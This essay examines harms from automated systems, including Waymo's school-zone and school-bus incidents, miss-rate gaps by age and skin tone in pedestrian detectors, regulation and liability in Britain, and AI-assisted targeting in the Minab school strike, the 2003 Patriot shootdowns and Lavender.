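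Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph by then. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company added that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. That may well be true, but the model puts the human in the same situation, already doing 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast beside a line of cars letting children out.

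The limit at that spot was 25 mph, so 17 was legal, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A rough calculation suggests that a car braking equally hard from the same point, but starting at 15 mph, would have stopped before it reached her. Over a given distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.

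The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is asking about this earlier choice. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary account, from March, gives no probable cause. Driving more slowly past every school would delay passengers by a few seconds each time. Someone at Waymo had to decide how to weigh that delay against the risk to a child, much as engineers set the penalty for a needless stop in the braking example.

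### A school bus in Austin

Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, which in Texas means other traffic must stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

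The software had correctly stopped the car, but then it accepted a remote worker's mistake and drove on. This is the reverse of automation bias, the usual worry about a human in the loop. Waymo could have designed the car to stay stopped as long as its cameras detected an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker said. Some cars would then have waited needlessly because of false detections, but that seems a minor drawback when a school bus is involved.

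Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Waymo had updated its software by mid-November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether that fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating, but it can only make recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

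Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, noting that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. But there are far more human drivers, and their total can't be meaningfully compared with Waymo's two dozen without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo's violations don't appear in its crash statistics because none ended in a collision.

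The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused, as reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company could turn down the request even though it came from the public body responsible for the children at risk.

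### Rolling stops and local habits

Companies also decide how strictly their cars obey traffic law. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which needs a driver to supervise it, once had a setting that let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many Americans drive like that, but the law requires a full stop. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature.

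Tesla has since added more aggressive driving modes, including one called "Mad Max" in 2025, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. Waymo's early cars were known for being timid, but in late 2025 a company manager said it had made them more assertive so that they could cope with busy streets in San Francisco. A regulator could object to rolling stops because the rule on stop signs is exact, but merging into a tight gap often breaks no specific rule, so the company has to decide how tight a gap is acceptable for the driver behind.

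There are good reasons for automated cars to copy local driving habits, but doing so can also reproduce bad ones. Other road users expect a car to behave like the cars they usually see, and a driver who expects the vehicle ahead to roll through a junction may run into it if it stops. One respondent to a British consultation warned that overcautious automated cars could provoke people into driving more aggressively. But nearly every driver in the NTSB's account of the Austin bus passed it, so a car that copied the traffic around it would have passed it as well.

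A self-driving car can use local habits to predict what other people will do, but those habits don't excuse bad driving of its own. In a city where drivers follow closely, it should brake earlier and more gently. Where they roll through stop signs, it should expect that and still stop itself. British pedestrians may generally cross wherever they like, while many American places restrict it, so a car moved from Phoenix to London should expect more people in the road and give them more room. Waymo began autonomous tests in London in 2026, and its co-founder said the core driving software was "generalizing very well", according to Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*. That is a claim about driving skill, and which local customs the car should respect is a separate decision.

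Strict obedience to traffic law can also cause problems. A car that will never cross a solid line could get stuck behind a broken-down lorry for hours or block an ambulance. Exceptions for such cases are sensible, but a legislature or regulator should write them into the rules, because a company that sets them in its fleet's software applies its own idea of a harmless violation to thousands of cars at once.

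### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for their use to make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport says the "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, who may be distracted, tired or drunk.

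It published ten draft principles in June 2026. Under them, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably and take particular care around people most at risk. Any human driving data that a company uses for imitation or comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard would go beyond planned United Nations rules and delay the safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because for years British trials will be too small to show whether a company has met it.

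Instead, officials will assess behaviour. This seems well suited to a case like Santa Monica, where an examiner could ask whether a good driver would have done 17 mph past that queue, without waiting until enough children had been injured for a statistical comparison. But this approach is also vaguer, and people in the department's workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. Dutch officials are considering a sharper definition for one type of automated system, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the duty to be "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to apply.

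The principles are not yet in force. The consultation has closed, officials are analysing the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports the standard and the absence of numerical targets.

### Who pays and who answers

If a car that is driving itself injures someone in Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes its insurer pay. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

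The rule may not cover the robotaxis now carrying passengers in London. Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service there on 3 September 2026 with a licensed safety driver at the wheel. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the 2018 Act probably doesn't apply while a person has to monitor the car. An injured pedestrian might then have to show that the safety driver or a company was negligent, which the Act was meant to make unnecessary.

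It is easier to arrange compensation than to assign blame. The 2024 Act makes a company answer to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives, and largely protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself. American traffic law is still mostly written for cars with drivers. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reported that, after the school-bus violations, Georgia state representative Clint Crowe pointed out that the usual penalties are fines and licence suspensions, and a driverless car has no driver whose licence can be suspended. This leaves a responsibility gap unless a company must answer for the car.

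### Safer on average

Waymo argues against waiting until the technology is perfect. It cites the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found through modelling that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo estimates that its fleet has had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A regulator that had banned the fleet until now would share responsibility for many of the injuries in those extra crashes, even though nobody could identify the people hurt.

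The objection is that average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Imagine a city where human drivers injure 300 people in cars and 100 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would injure 80 and 120. Total injuries would fall by half, but injuries to pedestrians, who neither bought the ride nor agreed to the change, would rise by a fifth. Someone who counts only the total would deploy the robotaxis. They might not be allowed under the British draft, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", although the draft doesn't specify how large an increase is disproportionate.

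According to Waymo's figures, injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, more than injury crashes overall, and those involving cyclists fell by 84%. Pedestrians never consented to the risk from robotaxis, but they never consented to the risk from human drivers either, and they now face less danger from a Waymo than from the average car. The case for deployment is strong for the fleet as a whole in the cities where it operates.

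However, the categories are broad. "Pedestrian" includes children near a school bus and people a detector might recognise less reliably, and either group could fare worse even as the total improved. New software can also introduce new kinds of mistakes and repeat them across a fleet. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

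Deployment can also be limited without being banned. Austin's school district asked Waymo only to pause at certain hours. Waymo could fairly answer that other crashes might increase if human drivers replaced its cars at those hours, and the district would need to take that seriously. But Waymo made the decision alone, and the possibility of other crashes is a reason to make it in public, with figures on both risks.

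Britain gives local bodies more say. Under the 2024 Act, a company that wants to run a taxi-like driverless service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The industry is uneasy about how far local control should go. Replying to a London Assembly report in October 2026, the trade body techUK said local consent works best when it follows the national framework "rather than diverging from it".

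## Pedestrian detectors and the people they miss

Robotaxis have to notice the people on the street. They rely partly on a pedestrian detector, a machine-learning system that locates people in camera images. Researchers have found that detectors miss some groups more often than others, children most of all. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of the images used to train a detector and the score its developers tried to improve.

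### How a detector learns and how researchers score it

People make the training data by drawing a box around each pedestrian in thousands of street photographs. The detector then predicts boxes, each with a confidence score, and a formula called the loss function measures how far these predictions are from the human-drawn boxes. Training adjusts the detector's internal settings to reduce the total loss. Every example usually has the same weight, so a group that makes up 3% of the examples has little influence on the result.

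Researchers then test the detector on new photographs. They normally count a pedestrian as detected if the area shared by the detector's box and the human's box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians without such a match:

miss rate = missed / (missed + detected).

A detector that misses 50 of 200 children has a miss rate of 25% for children. Lowering the decision threshold, the confidence required to count a detection, reduces misses but adds false alarms. Benchmarks therefore often use a log-average miss rate, which combines the miss rates at nine thresholds, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

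In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained detectors and kept the version of each with the lowest such score. They also criticise the usual test, which covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. One leading detector scored 8.7% on that group and 32.6% on more hidden people. These limits can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car. The researchers propose a separate score for clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to make an emergency stop from 30 km/h.

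### A skin-tone gap that mostly disappeared

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was an early test of whether pedestrian detection varies with skin tone. It used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and divided pedestrians into lighter and darker groups by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to predict how easily skin burns. Three online workers judged each training image, and at least two had to agree. Small figures were too hard to judge, so the study included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the training images, and 387 and 100 in the test images.

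Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it raises false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the human-drawn box by 75%, eight detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50% overlap, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. That result was uncertain. The researchers calculated that, with only 100 darker-skinned people, an estimate for that group could be off by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 16,000 pedestrians.

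They also changed the loss function to give more weight to errors on darker-skinned people. With triple weight, average precision at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, which could be chance, but in this case detection improved for the smaller group without getting worse for the larger one.

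In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K and added their own labels for age and sex. On average, the detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people. King's College London publicised the 7.5-point gap in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* and blamed it on training images that showed too few people with dark skin.

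But almost all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had exactly the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the revised version, which a journal published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall gap is only 0.44 points, and YOLOX and RetinaNet miss fewer than 4% of darker-skinned people in dry weather.

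The preprint also reported that the skin-tone gap grew from 7.1 points by day to 9.7 at night, but the same two detectors account for that as well. At night, the other six missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people. The 7.5-point figure is no longer good evidence that skin tone affects detection, though these results don't rule out an effect.

### Children, and women at night

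In the published version of their study, Li and colleagues report an age gap of 20.14 percentage points, slightly larger than in the preprint. The detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults. The two best detectors missed about 5% of adults but 26% of children.

An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), compared 33 older methods and also found that the best 24 all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Its test photographs included only about 40 children and were not taken from cars. Li and colleagues had 591 children in driving images, so their result is considerably stronger.

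Overall, the detectors' miss rates for men and women differed by only about one percentage point. In the preprint, the detectors missed about 20% of both by day, but 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men at night. They also did worse on women at night in the published version. In the preprint, they missed 68.5% of children at night, compared with 41.9% of adults, though the figure for children is based on only about 70 children.

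### Posture, and models that decide whether to stop

Newer research looks beyond age, sex and skin tone. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a fairly low confidence threshold, the miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 percentage points higher than for people seen from behind, and 3 points higher than for people facing the car. People seen from the side are often crossing the road. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle, as a parked car can when someone steps out from behind it, raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps.

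A car can also detect someone and still treat them differently. Some developers are experimenting with using large language models to decide what a car should do, partly because these models have broad general knowledge. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote descriptions of 3,157 street scenes with a pedestrian about to cross, and changed only the words describing that person. Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the description left out the pedestrian's sex, 61% when it described the pedestrian as female, and only 10% when it described them as paralysed. The larger GPT-4o nearly always chose to stop, with differences of around half a percentage point.

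Most of these models were small, all were well behind today's best, and they answered questions instead of driving. Human drivers are not neutral either. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for drivers to yield. Still, a developer who uses such a model could end up with a rule for yielding that no engineer wrote and no public body approved. Removing personal details from the input might help, since the models usually stopped more often without them.

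### Why detectors miss children

Children make up only about 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which proposes a detector for thermal cameras, notes that standard datasets lack age labels and often fail to show young pedestrians in varied conditions. To check whether the imbalance explained their result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, and the gap stayed at about 21 points. The mix of people in the test therefore probably didn't create the gap. But the detectors were already trained, so the check doesn't show whether training on more pictures of children would have helped.

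Children are also smaller, and detectors struggle with small figures. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of unfamiliarity by comparing each child with an adult who stands farther away and looks equally tall in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar check for posture by repeating their tests on large figures only, and the gaps remained. If size explains most of the age gap, sharper cameras or lower speeds near schools may help more than extra training pictures.

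All pedestrians are harder to detect in poor light, and in the preprint the detection gap between women and men appeared mainly in the darkest images. It is unclear why darkness would affect the detection of women more.

Labelling can hide or create gaps in detection. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely on age and sex, but they labelled only fairly large, mostly visible people, so the results are weak evidence about those who are hardest to see. Datasets also differ in their rules for drawing boxes around people. Wilson and colleagues note that boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in another common dataset generally don't. A detector trained on one dataset can score lower on the other for drawing a box that would have been correct on the first.

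Using an average score as the goal makes all this easier to overlook. If children are 3% of pedestrians, cutting their miss rate by 10 points lowers the overall rate by 0.3 points. Cutting the adult rate by 0.31 points does the same. A team that rewards engineers for improving the average gives them little reason to work on detecting children, even if everyone on the team cares about children's safety.

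### Equal miss rates or the fewest misses

Brandão argues that choosing a detector involves a value judgement, because one may protect some people better and another may protect others. Suppose a company can choose among three detectors, and tests each on 900 adults and 100 children:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 |
| B | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 |
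| C | 54 (6%) | 12 (12%) | 66 |

Detector A misses the fewest people, so it has the best average score. Detector B misses adults and children at equal rates. It misses ten fewer children than A but 45 more adults. Detector C misses eight fewer children than A and only one more person overall.

If every miss is equally bad, A is best. If missing a child is more than 1.125 times as bad as missing an adult, C is better than A, but B is the best of the three only if missing a child is more than 18 times as bad. Someone could also prefer C without valuing children's lives more, because they think no group should be four times as likely as another to be missed when fixing that adds so few misses overall. German law bars a car from weighting lives by age in an unavoidable crash, but it probably doesn't stop engineers from correcting a detector that is worse at finding children.

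Equality alone is a poor goal. A detector that missed 20% of both groups would achieve it, but would help no child and endanger 135 more adults than detector A. Among the real detectors in Brandão's data, the best one missed children almost twice as often as adults, one of the wider gaps, yet it still found more children than the next-best one. A company that rejected it for being unequal would have put children at greater risk.

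### From camera images to crashes

Makers of automated cars can fairly reply that these tests cover single camera images. Many deployed cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, and track people over time. Suppose a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in each image, and its errors in different images are independent. It would then miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in all five of five images. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 1.5, but children are about 20 times as likely as adults to go unnoticed. Real errors are not independent, since a child behind a parked car may be hidden in all five images.

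Software can also re-check the parts of an image where a missed object would matter most. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) places imaginary objects in the scene, checks where one would change the car's plan, and re-examines those areas. On three datasets, it found 24–45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass missed. In images where the car needed to brake, the second pass raised the detection rate for the most important object from 70–90% to 92–97%.

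The reply is therefore a strong argument against treating a miss rate as a crash rate, but it doesn't show that the gap for children disappears. Brandão points out that lidar data can be unrepresentative too, and a small body reflects fewer laser pulses than a large one at the same distance. Crash records can't yet show whether the gap remains, because Waymo's six pedestrian injury crashes are far too few to break down by age.

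Better evidence probably already exists in the companies' driving logs. For each pedestrian, an independent auditor would need to know the distances at which the person first came into view and the whole system first registered them, and how the car responded. The auditor could then compare children with adults at the same speed, in the same light and equally hidden, and make similar comparisons by skin tone, sex and wheelchair use. A fleet passes so many people that the auditor would not have to wait for injuries. Privacy is an obstacle, especially with pictures of children, but the auditor could work inside the company and publish only totals. Regulators could also run child- and adult-sized dummies across a test track in front of the same car, by day and by night.

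## AI-assisted missile targeting and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. US target records described the building as part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for years. Planners used an AI system called Maven to prepare the day's targets, which people reviewed and approved.

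The school at Minab was clearly visible in satellite images, and at least one analyst had noticed the change, but nobody corrected the record that planners used. This differs from the failure of a pedestrian detector that misses a child because it doesn't recognize the child in an image.

### The strike and the death toll

The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Some Pentagon staff knew this within hours, according to a September Bloomberg investigation that Hindustan Times summarises. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike and noted that the Pentagon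 had still not released its findings more than 120 days later. The findings remained unreleased in mid-September.

The missiles themselves seem to have worked. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from the attack on the IRGC compound next door.

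Nobody has established a final death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but news reports disagree about whom that figure covers. Gulf News reports 168 people killed, most of them children, while Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. It also cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an Iranian official figure of at least 175. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths from Minab and a second strike, at Lamerd. It attributed 22 of them to Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Bloomberg's September investigation reported at least 123 children killed. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, documented the victims' names and ages, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts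 the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. Most of these counts are consistent with about 120 children killed.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over. In February 2024, a US Central Command official said that computer vision from Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars says this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged such use in individual strikes.

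The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. It puts satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one map, where planners can see what the military has recorded at each point. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the system also helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the Iran campaign.

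The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Palantir's software included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. It also reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean that Claude found new targets in intelligence reports or that it ranked sites already on a list. The difference matters for Minab because the site had probably been on a list for years. No public evidence shows what, if anything, Claude produced about the school.

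Targeting the building in Minab did not require software to recognise it, because its coordinates and supposed purpose were already in a database. The error rate that critics often cite for Maven is for recognising objects, and the data are two years older than the strike. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions.

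### How the school stayed on file as a military site

In 2013 the building stood inside the IRGC compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the building and the compound, and a separate entrance to the school. Images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and areas for assemblies. But according to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the building when it was part of the naval base and never changed the label.

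In 2019 an analyst reviewing possible targets noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The remark never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating the database. These details come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's June reporting. Targeting officials were using images about seven years old.

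The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that it had long-standing deficiencies. Its replacement, a more automated system called MARS, is years behind schedule. A Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both targets and the no-strike list of protected sites. A school wrongly recorded as a naval building is therefore both a candidate for attack and missing from the no-strike list.

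The military had dealt with outdated target data before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets, while those planning the strikes on Iran had days.

### The warnings and the first day's list

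In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's software for developing targets flagged some records that needed to be verified again, and that commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. The CNN report, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), rests on three anonymous sources, two of whom said that the decision to set the alerts aside contributed directly to the school strike.

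Analysts had also run out of time to refresh every record. They started with mobile and high-threat targets and left fixed sites until last, which was sensible because a missile launcher can move overnight. But that didn't justify striking the unchecked buildings on the first day, because a fixed site will usually still be there a week later, after someone has checked it.

Someone has to decide how old a record may be before an alert like this delays a strike, and a commander who waives the alert raises that limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 500 fixed sites with outdated records contains a school or something like it, and that a strike there would kill 150 people. Each unchecked strike would then kill 0.3 civilians on average, and a commander who approved 500 of them should expect about one strike like the one in Minab. If a fresh look takes two hours per site, checking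 all 500 would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. Anyone who waives the alerts accepts some risk of civilian deaths to save that time.

Delay can also lead to deaths in war. Enemy forces that the first wave doesn't hit can shoot back, and a longer preparation may reveal the attack. The argument for striking quickly is strongest for launchers and air defences, and much weaker for a building that nobody had checked because it was low priority.

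Political decisions as well as software drove the pace of targeting. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by The New Indian Express, talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and the military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News reports that staff took hours to compile target lists in earlier wars, but did much of that work in minutes with Maven's help.

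The Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. There were once about 200 of them, and former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission. At Central Command, which ran the war, a team of ten shrank to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. These teams map where civilians live and work near a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site.

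US doctrine also offers commanders an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step before the opening day of a war. Central Command vetted targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it carried out the optional process. The law of war is stricter than the doctrine. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A two-hour check of a building that cannot move seems feasible.

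### Who or what was to blame

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion. Former military leaders told Semafor that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab, they said, would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to check its intelligence.

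Bloomberg's September investigation gives AI a larger role. It draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Staff expected the system to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because they trusted the system to make a check it may never have been instructed to make.

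Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. That may be a complete legal defense, but it confirms the weakness that Bloomberg's sources described. The users thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir says that was never its job. Either the users or Palantir could have discovered the misunderstanding before the war by entering a few deliberately outdated records and seeing whether anyone noticed.

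These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because all of them start from a false record that people created and failed to correct. AI probably made the error more dangerous by letting planners prepare many more targets than they could verify, and by giving some planners the false impression that the targets had been verified. The false record existed before Maven, so the old process could also have led to a strike on the school, but planners would have found it harder to reach a low-priority building on the first day.

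CNN's account puts more blame on senior commanders. If they saw general warnings that records were old and went ahead anyway, the main failure was a decision rather than misplaced trust. The UN mission's findings also suggest this. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that US forces acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. This does not fit well with the claim that the building was struck only because of an old label, although planners may have had both reasons.

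The White House responded that the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department rejected the findings and accused the council of anti-American rhetoric. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people. The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need.

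Nobody has shown that software decided by itself to attack the school. The public also doesn't know whether Maven ranked the building, what the commander who approved it saw on the screen, or whether that commander saw a warning about this particular record. People made the important choices, though the public doesn't know who they were, and US doctrine makes commanders responsible for those choices. The case is therefore weak evidence of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

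### Patriot batteries in 2003

In an earlier case, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software itself created the false labels. The US Army used Patriot batteries to defend troops against missiles. A Patriot's computer classifies what its radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote. On 23 March, one battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal did not get through, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

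The British Ministry of Defence's investigation of the Tornado shootdown found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. Broad rules protect a battery's crew from unexpected missiles but make the battery more likely to fire on friendly aircraft, so whoever wrote them traded some of the pilots' safety for the crew's. The investigators also found that the army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

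A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at Patriot-defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have labelled about four friendly aircraft as missiles, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been false. A crew that knew only the low error rate would have had little idea of this. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

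The Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile heading for their radar would have hit it within moments. No such deadline applied to the building in Minab, where commanders and politicians had chosen the timetable and could have allowed more time.

### Lavender and a number for civilian deaths

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used it in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By their account, Lavender learned from data about known militants, then scored other residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled those militants. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

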